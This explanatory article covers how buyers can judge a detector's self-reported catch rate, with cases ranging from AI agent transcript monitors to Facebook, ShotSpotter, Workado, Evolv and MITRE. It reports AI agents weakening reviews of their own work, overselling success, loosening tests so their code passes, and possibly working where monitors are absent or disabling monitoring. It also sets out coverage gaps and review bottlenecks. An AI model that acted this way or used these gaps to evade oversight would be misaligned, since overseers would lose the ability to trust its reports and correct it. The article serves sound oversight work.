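# How far to trust AI monitors that report their own catch rates

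## What a catch rate is, and why a monitor cannot count its own misses

A monitor is a system, often an AI model, that reads a stream of activity and flags whatever looks harmful, so that people need to review only what it flags. Companies use monitors where there is more activity than anyone could read. Spam filters and bank fraud alerts do a similar job, and "detector" is the general word for all such systems. The people who sell or run a detector often describe its quality with a single number, the catch rate, which is the share of all harmful items that it flagged. To calculate it, someone has to know how many harmful items the detector missed, which is hard to find out.

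One kind of monitor checks the work of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. Each session leaves a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did. At developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate model reads these transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers then judge the flagged ones and decide what to do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls this monitoring "offline" because the agent has already acted by the time the monitor reads the transcript. The worry is that an agent might, for example, sabotage the safety research it is supposed to be helping with.

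A network security product works in much the same way, but it reads records of logins, file transfers and connections to outside addresses. If a laptop in the accounts department starts sending gigabytes to an unfamiliar server at three in the morning, the product raises an alert, and an analyst finds out whether someone is stealing data or the laptop is running a backup.

### The four cells

Every item is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flagged it or did not. That gives four cells.

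| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hits (H) | False alarms (F) |
| Not flagged | Misses (M) | Correct passes (C) |

Four ratios follow from the table:

- Catch rate = H / (H + M), the share of harmful items that the monitor flagged. Statisticians call it recall or sensitivity.
- Precision = H / (H + F), the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- False alarm rate = F / (F + C), the share of harmless items that the monitor flagged.
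- Prevalence = (H + M) / (H + F + M + C), the share of all items that are harmful.

Catch rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of hits as the numerator. Precision divides hits by all flagged items, the upper row of the table, so an operator can calculate it by reviewing the flags. The catch rate divides hits by hits plus misses, the left-hand column, and the misses are among unflagged items that nobody had a reason to open.

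Prevalence is often low, and it varies a good deal between datasets. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to score about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely weakened the review of their own work without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.0% in Transluce's own traffic. They severely oversold their success in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI judges are themselves detectors and Zhang took particular care to avoid false alarms in the severe category, which usually means missing some real cases.

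### Moving the threshold

Many monitors give each item a suspicion score and flag the items that reach a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate because the monitor flags more harmful items, but it also flags more harmless ones. Raising the threshold reduces both. A monitor's catch rate therefore depends on the threshold, and is incomplete without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

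In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read transcripts of agents taking standard tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. Two models graded each transcript from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. When the researchers averaged the two grades and rounded down, the scanner for leaked answers caught 39% of the cases human graders had identified, with a false alarm rate of 4%. When a flag from either model was enough, it caught 75%, with a false alarm rate of 20%.

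Those false alarm rates would be unworkable on a large platform. On a million harmless sessions, 4% is 40,000 flags and 20% is 200,000. Operators at that scale flag far fewer sessions. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly one to two transcripts in every thousand, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Making a monitor's threshold stricter so that it flags less can increase its misses but cannot reduce them.

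Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Suppose a scanner at the looser setting, which catches 75% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, reads 10,000 transcripts. If 2% are harmful, it produces 150 hits and 1,960 false alarms, a precision of about 7%. If only 0.1% are harmful, the same scanner produces seven or eight hits and about 2,000 false alarms, and its precision falls below 0.4%. A monitor can therefore have poor precision simply because few transcripts are harmful. Nor is good precision evidence that it caught most of the harmful ones.

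### An invented company with a 95% monitor

Suppose a company's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month under an outside supplier's monitor. In one month the monitor flags 1,000 sessions. Reviewers read all 1,000 and confirm that 400 are harmful. Separately, staff come across 20 harmful sessions during their own work and report them. The monitor had flagged 19 of those 20, so the supplier reports a catch rate of 95%.

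Here is the table with everything the company knows from its monitor and its reviewers.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | nobody has counted | nobody has counted | 999,000 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 1,000,000 |

The upper row is complete. Precision is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, which is respectable for rare events. In the lower row, the company has only the total. Staff reports identify one miss, a session that the monitor passed and a person found, so the true number is at least 1. Nobody has opened the other 998,999 sessions. A dashboard with a 0 or a 1 in the cell for misses would show how many people happened to find, which a reader could easily mistake for how many occurred.

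The catch rate for the month is 400 / (400 + M), where M is the number of misses and could be almost anything. Three invented values of M show how little the company's other figures would help in estimating it.

| Misses, had somebody counted them | Catch rate | Precision | False alarm rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 40% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 50% | 40% | 0.06% | 0.08% |
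| 3,600 | 10% | 40% | 0.06% | 0.40% |

Precision does not change, and the false alarm rate changes only in the fourth decimal place, because a few thousand sessions barely change a pool of nearly a million harmless ones. Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor sorted correctly, is no better a guide. In the bottom row of the table it would be 99.58%, even though the monitor misses nine out of ten harmful sessions.

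The monitor cannot count its misses from its own records. It left all 999,000 sessions unflagged, and running the same model again at the same threshold would mostly give the same results. To recognise a miss, the company needs information from outside the monitor: a person who reads the session, another detector, or a case whose status was already known. The staff reports provide such information, but only about what staff happened to notice. GovAI makes the same objection to a real figure, OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged.

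### Before the monitor and after it

The table holds only sessions that the monitor read. Coverage is the share of all activity that the monitor reads, and it cannot flag anything outside that share. Estimating coverage takes work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers focused on what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The researchers had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff.

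Companies tend to qualify their statements about coverage. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's assessment applies to its "most-used internal platform" and that OpenAI reports monitoring across "most" deployment settings. Coverage also changes over time. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", so a coverage figure from before that change would describe a different system. There is a good case for keeping coverage apart from detection ability, because even a monitor that is excellent at reading transcripts will miss anything in the ones it never receives. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists the two as separate claims for independent evaluators to test.

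A flagged session also has to reach a reviewer. In the invented company, reviewers read every flagged session, which is a generous assumption. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Pistillo and colleagues report that around 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach human reviewers after automated filtering and AI summaries. Most of what the filters drop may well be harmless, but a filter can also drop a hit. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how often those transcripts reach human review.

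The end-to-end rate is the share of all harmful items that the monitor sees and flags and that a human then acts on. If harmful activity is spread evenly across what the monitor sees and what it doesn't, the rates of the stages multiply. For illustration, suppose a monitor sees 80% of activity and flags 95% of the harmful items it sees, and humans act on half of the correct flags. The end-to-end rate is then 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50, or 38%. Assuming an even spread is generous, because an agent or intruder with something to hide has a reason to work where the monitor is absent.

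### Three separate sources of error

Some misses leave no record to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging for contractors. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so anyone counting incidents in the review queue would have found none from this traffic. Anthropic later ran one of its models over every human message from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Those flags are not confirmed harm. Careful human reading can miss violations too. Mohl and colleagues warn that their graders may have overlooked some, in which case even the column marked "harmful" is incomplete.

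A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the way cases were picked for counting is related to the result. Statisticians call it verification bias when mostly flagged items have their true status checked. The invented company's count is badly biased in this way. It knows of 401 harmful sessions, the 400 that reviewers confirmed and one that only staff found. The monitor flagged 400 of the 401, so its catch rate is 99.8%, which is correct for known cases but worthless for the rest. Hiring more reviewers to read more flags would not help, because they would still see only sessions above the threshold. Mohl and colleagues had people grade both flagged and unflagged transcripts, then reweighted the results to match the full set. Only a design like that can reveal a catch rate as low as 39%.

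The reported figure can also depend on the interests of whoever reports it. The supplier of the invented monitor could defend 99.8%, 95% or "not known" with true numbers. Because it wants to win a contract, it may print the most flattering of these in its brochure without falsifying anything.

### The checks available to a buyer

A buyer deciding whether to accept the 95% figure can use seven checks. Some developers already use several of them on their own systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), for example, lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming.

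- Finding out what the figure counts means getting the two numbers behind the percentage and the rule by which cases entered them.
- Finding out who measured it means establishing who chose the cases, who judged them, and what those people stood to gain.
- In a random sample of unflagged items, people read a few of the sessions that the monitor let through and estimate from them how many harmful ones the rest contain.
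- A second detector, run over the same traffic, turns up some of the first one's misses, and the overlap between the two lists allows an estimate of the hidden total, a method known as capture-recapture.
- Ground-truth seeding is the practice of mixing cases whose true status the tester knows into test material, to estimate a catch rate.
- Canary injection sends harmless, recognisable test items through the live system to see whether the whole chain responds.
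- In external red teaming, people from outside the organisation try to defeat the monitor and report what they find.

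## Find out what the reported figure counts

A catch rate is one count divided by another, but a brochure usually gives only the resulting percentage. The first check is to find both counts and what qualifies an item for each. The denominator deserves more attention because it should include the monitor's misses, and a miss is counted only if somebody had a way of finding it.

Facebook's best-known figure on hate speech did not count misses. The makers of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, count a miss only when the police report one. Some evaluations of AI classifiers lead with accuracy, which can rise while the catch rate falls.

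### Facebook's proactive rate

Facebook finds some of the hate speech on its platform with software and some through reports from users. Its "proactive rate" compares the two:

Proactive rate = removed content that Facebook found before a user reported it / all content that Facebook removed

The rate for hate speech was 23.6% when the company began publishing it. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, reports that it was over 97% by October 2021. The rise was a real achievement, since software had largely replaced users as the source of removals. But the rate is calculated only from removed content, so it leaves out hateful posts that stayed up.

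The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. That figure leaves out hate speech Facebook didn't find. The article also reports that the company's own researchers estimated, in internal documents leaked by former product manager Frances Haugen, that it was removing less than 5% of all hate speech on the platform. The Wall Street Journal gave a range of 3 to 5%, weighted by how often people viewed the posts. A company spokeswoman dismissed the findings as "based on selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context".

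The high figure and the low one can both be correct. If Facebook removed 5,000 of 100,000 hateful posts and had found 4,850 of those 5,000 itself, its proactive rate would be 97%, but 95,000 posts would still be up. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. If users stopped reporting posts, or Facebook stopped acting on their reports, the rate would climb towards 100% while more hate speech stayed online.

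In his reply to the leaks, Rosen conceded the main point, that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He also objected to judging the company by removals. Facebook removes a post automatically only when its software's confidence is very high, because a looser rule would delete posts by people describing or condemning the abuse they had received. At lower confidence, Facebook may show the post to fewer people, or stop recommending the group it came from. These measures reduce harm without adding to the count of removals. His objection is fair, so a buyer has to ask what "caught" covers as well as "harmful".

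Rosen preferred to measure prevalence, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines as the share of content views that land on rule-breaking material. This differs from the share of all items that are harmful. The prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that staff estimate prevalence by sampling content and labelling violations. Such a sample can include posts that no software flagged and no user reported, so it is far better evidence about misses than the proactive rate.

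Prevalence measures what got through and doesn't count what Facebook stopped, so it still isn't a catch rate. It would fall if people posted less hate speech, even if the software stayed the same. It can also make a large number look small, since 5 views in 10,000 is 500,000 in every billion.

### What Meta reports now

Meta publishes its figures twice a year. For hateful conduct, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still gives the proactive rate, alongside prevalence, the amount of content the company acted on, and the numbers of appeals and restored posts. Meta also uses the same kind of fraction in newer areas, such as scam ads. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a share of removed ads, so it doesn't show how many scam ads ran and were never removed.

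Meta has also begun to publish its precision, meaning the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was therefore a mistake. For an earlier quarter, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced. That figure is a share of everything people posted, while precision is a share of only the content Meta acted on. A buyer who saw only the earlier figure might think that errors were about a hundred times rarer.

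Even a measure based on sampling depends on how reviewers label the sample. Measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta has since started using AI tools to help measure prevalence. If a model labels the sample, the estimate will omit any violation the model fails to recognise.

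The rules themselves can change too. In 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policies to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also limited its proactive searches to violations of its most serious policies, and removals of hateful content fell sharply, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that racist and gendered abuse had jumped on the platform. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). These statements could both be true, because abuse that the new rules permit is no longer a violation and so would not raise the prevalence of violations.

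### ShotSpotter and the misses nobody reports

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect loud bangs and locate them. Employees of its maker, SoundThinking, listen to the recording and decide, usually within a minute, whether to send the police an alert. SoundThinking claims the system is 97% accurate. This figure accounts for misses, unlike Facebook's proactive rate, but a miss counts only after several people in turn have passed it on.

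Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) describes how SoundThinking reviews possible errors. A police department has to report the possible error to SoundThinking, which opens a ticket. SoundThinking's staff then review the incident and decide whether there was an error. They may conclude that the system sent an alert when there was no gunfire, classified real gunfire as noise, failed to detect it, or placed it more than 25 metres from the true location. They may instead reject the complaint, for example because the shot was indoors or outside the coverage area.

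An incident therefore counts as correct unless somebody complains and SoundThinking agrees. If officers respond to an alert, find nothing and don't write to the company, the alert counts as a success. If the sensors miss a shot and nobody calls the police, the miss doesn't appear in the data. Brendan Max argues in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) that the method treats a lack of feedback as perfect performance, even though police never learn of most gunfire and lack the time to report many of the possible errors they do see. Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, so he has a professional interest in challenging this evidence, but his objection follows from the auditors' own description of the data.

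SoundThinking commissioned the 2023 audit and an earlier one, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022). The auditors compared a sample of the monthly scorecards sent to customers with the underlying data and found that the two matched. They also recalculated the accuracy rate for each year from 2019 to 2022 and got between 97.42% and 97.82%. These checks rule out simple arithmetic errors and missing records.

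They also tested whether customers who rarely complain were inflating the figure. When they left out the tenth of customers with the lowest reporting rates, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point; the largest drop in the 2022 audit was from 97.39% to 96.65%. In another test, they assumed that the quietest customers had complained as often as a customer at the tenth percentile, and that all the extra complaints were justified. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point.

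These tests compare customers with one another, so they can't detect a problem that all customers share. Even a conscientious police department can't report a missed shot it never heard about. Both audits open with a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. That estimate is the main argument for buying SoundThinking's microphones, but it also means that customer reports are a poor way to count the shots the microphones miss.

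Suppose a detector catches 970 real gunshots and customers report 30 misses. The reported rate is 970 / 1,000, or 97%. The true rate depends on what share of the misses customers reported.

| Share of misses reported | True number of misses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 97% |
| Half | 60 | 94% |
| One in ten | 300 | 76% |
| One in fifty | 1,500 | 39% |

If people reported missed shots as often as Brookings estimates they report gunfire generally, 12% of the time, the true detection rate would be about 80%. That figure is not a reliable estimate of ShotSpotter's real performance. Brookings used ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts would have inflated the share of gunfire that seemed to go unreported. People may also report missed shots more or less often than other gunfire. Police will usually learn of a shooting that injures someone, while a single shot too faint for the sensors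 may also be too faint for the neighbours. The example shows only that a reported rate of 97% is compatible with a wide range of true rates, which the audits could not narrow.

### The New York contract

New York's police department, the NYPD, wrote a similar fraction into its contract with the company. From 2022 the system had to reach 90% on this formula:

Performance = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

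A "false negative" here is gunfire that the system picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed, so both of the terms added in the denominator are misses. The problem is that the numerator counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, as the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* pointed out in June 2024. A miss counts only if the police learn of the shooting from a 911 call or a patrol and notify the company.

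False alarms can therefore improve the score. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives, so the score was 105 / 135, or 78%. If the system had sent 165 more alerts that month, all of them for firecrackers, the score would have been 270 / 300, the 90% in the contract.

The auditors looked at what officers found when they responded to alerts. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Across the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. In the first half of 2023 it never rose above 13%, yet the system scored over 90% on the contract formula in all five boroughs.

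Both the police and the company objected to using confirmed shootings as a measure. In its reply to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that a lack of evidence at the scene does not prove that nobody fired. Revolvers don't eject their casings, people who fire from a car may drive away with the casings inside, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company attached recordings of incidents that police had not confirmed, which it said were plainly gunfire. The NYPD added that later investigation might confirm some alerts, although it does not track how many.

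Nobody knows whether the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real, so it is as much a mistake to count them all as false alarms as to count them all as hits. If the officers' other judgments were right, the share of June 2023 alerts that were real (the precision, not the catch rate) was between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real.

The reply also weakens the company's own case. SoundThinking explains why so many alerts lack a matching 911 call by citing an NYPD estimate that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents in the city are not reported to 911. But the contract formula relies heavily on those calls to reveal misses. The unreported share varies with the type of shooting. The auditors found 911 calls for 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, or 73%, but confirmed shootings are hardly typical, partly because a 911 call is one of the ways police confirm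 a shooting.

The formula also uses different standards of proof for hits and misses. An alert counts as a hit if a SoundThinking employee judges it to be gunfire after listening to a recording, but a shooting counts as a miss only if it is confirmed. If hits also needed confirmation, and police had confirmed 13% of Manhattan's alerts in February 2022, the citywide share for June 2023, there would have been about 14 confirmed hits against 30 known misses. The catch rate would then have been 32% instead of 78%. That is probably too low, because some unconfirmed alerts will have been real, though an equally loose standard for misses would have added more misses too.

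### Accuracy in place of the catch rate

Sometimes a supplier has a sound test with known answers but reports the wrong measure, usually accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare, and it can lead a buyer to choose the worse of two monitors.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI classifiers do better when they reason before they answer. In one experiment, they trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to sort prompts and AI responses into safe and unsafe. They ran it in two modes, one where it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and one where it gave the verdict immediately. They compared the results at the default threshold with those at a stricter one, set so that the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe items.

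| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | about 77% |
| Catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |

The version with reasoning had higher accuracy, but at the strict threshold it caught about a third as many unsafe items as the version without reasoning.

This happened because reasoning changed the model's confidence. Without reasoning, the model often gave moderate scores, including on items it got wrong, so a higher threshold could remove many false alarms and keep a fair number of hits. With reasoning, most scores moved close to 0 or 1, and the model became nearly certain even when it was wrong. No threshold can separate false alarms from real hits when both score equally high. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

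The version with reasoning also had two very different catch rates for unsafe items, 76.9% and 13.8%. The higher one came from the default threshold, which also wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe items. Both are true catch rates for the same model on the same tests, so a supplier could print either. Both settings flag far more safe items than the invented company's monitor, which flags 0.06%. The company would need a catch rate measured at about that level, because one measured with 1% of safe items flagged would probably be higher than its monitor's real catch rate.

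Confidence scores that a model writes out can also be too coarse for setting a precise threshold. For this reason, when Chegini and colleagues asked another model, QwQ-32B, to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, its catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell to zero on several of the test sets.

These results don't show that monitors should avoid reasoning. The researchers tested a limited set of models, all from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning sometimes helped. On a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the answers that the source text did not support when it used reasoning, and 26.6% when it did not. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%, and across tests of this kind the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Buyers of other monitors also need figures measured at the threshold they will use.

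### What 19 out of 20 describes

The invented supplier's 95% means that its monitor flagged 19 of the 20 sessions that employees came across, recognised as harmful and reported. The figure leaves out the other 381 harmful sessions that the monitor flagged and reviewers confirmed, as well as the misses that no employee noticed.

Employees tend to notice obvious cases, such as an agent deleting a shared folder. If an agent quietly loosens a software test so that its own code passes, there may be nothing to notice for months. The deleted folder is probably easier for the monitor to detect too, so the 95% is measured largely on obvious cases that the monitor was likely to catch.

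Suppose there were 800 harmful sessions in the month, 400 obvious and 400 subtle. The monitor flagged 380 of the obvious ones (95%) and 20 of the subtle ones (5%). Together these are the 400 hits that reviewers confirmed, so the overall catch rate is 50%. If staff noticed only obvious cases, the catch rate calculated from their reports would be about 95%.

Employee reports can also bias the catch rate downward. If a monitor stops sessions as they happen, employees may never see the harm it prevented, and their reports will consist mostly of misses. In either case, the buyer needs to know how the reported sessions were discovered before drawing any conclusion from them.

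The sample is also small. Even if the 20 sessions had been a random sample of all harmful sessions, catching 19 would be compatible with a true catch rate from about 75% to nearly 100%.

The staff reports are still useful as a minimum test. If the monitor had flagged only 5 of the 20, the company would have had good reason to reject it, since a monitor that misses obvious cases is unlikely to do better on subtle ones. The supplier could accurately write that its monitor flagged 19 of the 20 harmful sessions that staff noticed and reported, but it has no basis for claiming that the monitor catches 95% of all harmful sessions.

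### Questions to put to the supplier

The supplier should answer in writing and include the counts. If it cannot explain how anyone would have discovered a miss, the buyer should treat the catch rate as unknown.

- What are the two counts behind the percentage, and what period and what traffic do they cover?
- How does a miss get into the bottom number? Who has to notice it, who has to report it, and who can reject the report?
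- If nobody complains about an item, do you count it as correct, leave it out, or check it?
- Do you require the same standard of proof for a hit as for a miss?
- What definition of "harmful" did you use, and has it changed since your last published figure?
- Does "caught" mean that the monitor flagged the item, that the system blocked it, or that a person acted on it?
- What was the false alarm rate at the threshold where you measured the catch rate, and is that the threshold we would be running?
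- What was the catch rate for each type of harm, and how many of the cases were ones that an ordinary employee would have overlooked?

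## Find out who measured it and who gains

A supplier can answer all of those questions truthfully and still leave the buyer with a misleading figure. It usually chooses the test cases, the product's settings and the results that go into the brochure, and it can refuse to enter a test. Each of these choices can raise the figure.

A maker can overstate its monitor's catch rate just by choosing which test results to publish. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful cases, and its maker runs ten tests of 50 cases each. The results will vary by chance around 80%, and the best of the ten will average about 88%. If the maker prints only that one, the brochure will report the test accurately but overstate how well the monitor works. Choosing easier test material can inflate the figure much more.

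People on the buyer's side may also prefer a high figure. At the invented company, the supplier wants to renew its contract, and the manager who picked the monitor would rather not tell the board that it misses things. Neither gains from finding a miss until one causes damage. The 95% may still be right, and a supplier often knows its product better than anyone. But the buyer should find out who made each choice before relying on the number.

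### Workado and the choice of test material

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its website advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and claimed that the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Many of its customers were marketers checking their own copy. The US Federal Trade Commission said in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that Workado had not built the model behind the tool and had never tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

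Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They published its test results for academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and Workado advertised the result for academic text.

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
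| Best accuracy on non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

The gap is unsurprising. Research abstracts are short, formal and similar to one another, so whatever distinguishes ChatGPT's abstracts from a scientist's may not appear in a blog post or a product description. The model was also trained on the output of only one AI system.

The last figure in the table is a catch rate, but the FTC called it an "accuracy rate" in its press release and compared the product to a coin toss. That comparison undersells the model. If half of the non-academic texts were AI-written, and the 74.5% and 53.2% came from the same run, the model correctly passed about 96% of the human-written texts, while a coin toss would have passed only half. Regulators announcing a case also have a reason to pick the most striking number. Even so, a tool that misses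 nearly half of AI-written marketing copy falls far short of its advertisement.

The FTC made its order against Workado final in 2025. The company may not claim that a detector works unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. That evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Workado must also keep the evidence and describe it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim.

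The order binds only Workado, but any buyer can apply the same rule. The supplier of an agent monitor should be able to show buyers a test of the current version, on traffic like theirs, dated before the claim. A catch rate measured on customer-service chats is weak evidence of how well the monitor works on agents that write and run code.

### Evolv's two reports on one test

Evolv Technologies makes Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner for schools, stadiums and hospitals. Schools make up about half of the company's business. The company advertised that visitors could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets, and that the scanner would pick out weapons and ignore harmless belongings.

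In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The next year Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did relatively well, but withheld a 52-page version. IPVM, a firm that analyses security products, obtained the longer version through a public records request only because somebody released it by mistake. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that in the longer version the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns and caught only 58% of knives.

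Evolv had promoted the test as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC took the company to court in November 2024. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the two counts in the complaint. One concerned the scanner's performance. In the other, which concerned the test, the FTC alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped the centre design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

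In its count about performance, the FTC alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity settings, and that false alarms rose to as much as 50% at higher ones. In one case the FTC described, the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all harmless visitors, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. Evolv advertised both fast entry and good detection, but according to the complaint, customers had to give up some of one to get more of the other.

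Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told NBC that it disagreed with them and that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. Its interim chief executive told the BBC that the inquiry concerned "past marketing language". The settlement leaves open how well the scanner works, but the complaint disputed the company's claims about detection as well as the tone of its marketing, and buyers had little except those claims by which to judge the scanner.

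The court order lists ten subjects on which Evolv may make no misleading or unsupported claim, including "testing, or the results of any testing". Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv needs evidence that holds up against "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". This addresses selective publication, because a company with one favourable report and one unfavourable report must take both into account before it advertises.

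### Why customers rarely correct the figure

Customers are more likely to notice a detector's false alarms than its misses, because each false alarm takes up somebody's time, while nobody sees a miss unless harm follows. A school, for example, learns that a knife got through only if a pupil shows it to someone or uses it.

The school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. NBC reports that the scanners found five knives and repeatedly raised alarms over laptops. Both findings cover only items the scanners flagged, so the district cannot tell whether they caught nearly all the knives or a small fraction.

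A trial period doesn't necessarily show how much a detector misses. The court order gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts, but it excluded those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had been able to judge the scanner for themselves. A month's pilot shows how long the queues are and how often a binder sets off the alarm, but to learn anything about missed knives, the school would have to send staff through carrying knives. Customers who see only false alarms will also ask for fewer of them, and the easiest way for a supplier to reduce them is to lower the sensitivity, which also causes more misses.

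Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools stayed with the company. This is poor evidence that its scanners work, since a school can be satisfied simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. Contracts also usually ran for several years, and leaving meant buying a replacement. The Utica district in New York canceled only after a stabbing.

Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to test its products independently. That is good advice, but it is expensive for each school to follow alone, and testing with a handful of knives gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. It makes more sense for one outside laboratory to run a large test and publish the results.

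### MITRE's tests and the 100% claims

The best-known tests of this kind for network security are the ATT&CK Evaluations, which MITRE, a US non-profit, began in 2019. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers use, such as stealing a password or moving from one machine to the next. Each year MITRE imitates the methods of one or more attackers in a test network and records how participating vendors' products respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that 12 to 15 people work on the evaluations.

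In 2025 MITRE tested security products by imitating Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* explains that some tests measured what a product detected, and others measured whether it stopped the attack and how much the attacker had achieved by then. One test contained only harmless activity, so anything a product blocked was a false alarm. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos failed it. MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to tell an attacker's actions from an administrator's normal work.

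MITRE's evaluations are far better evidence than a vendor's brochure, because MITRE knows every step of the attack and can count the steps that a product missed. But vendors still make important choices. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test", because MITRE announces the attacker beforehand and vendors can adjust their products along the way. In 2024 some vendors used settings that turned background noise into alerts. Such settings raise the catch rate, but a real security team could not work with them.

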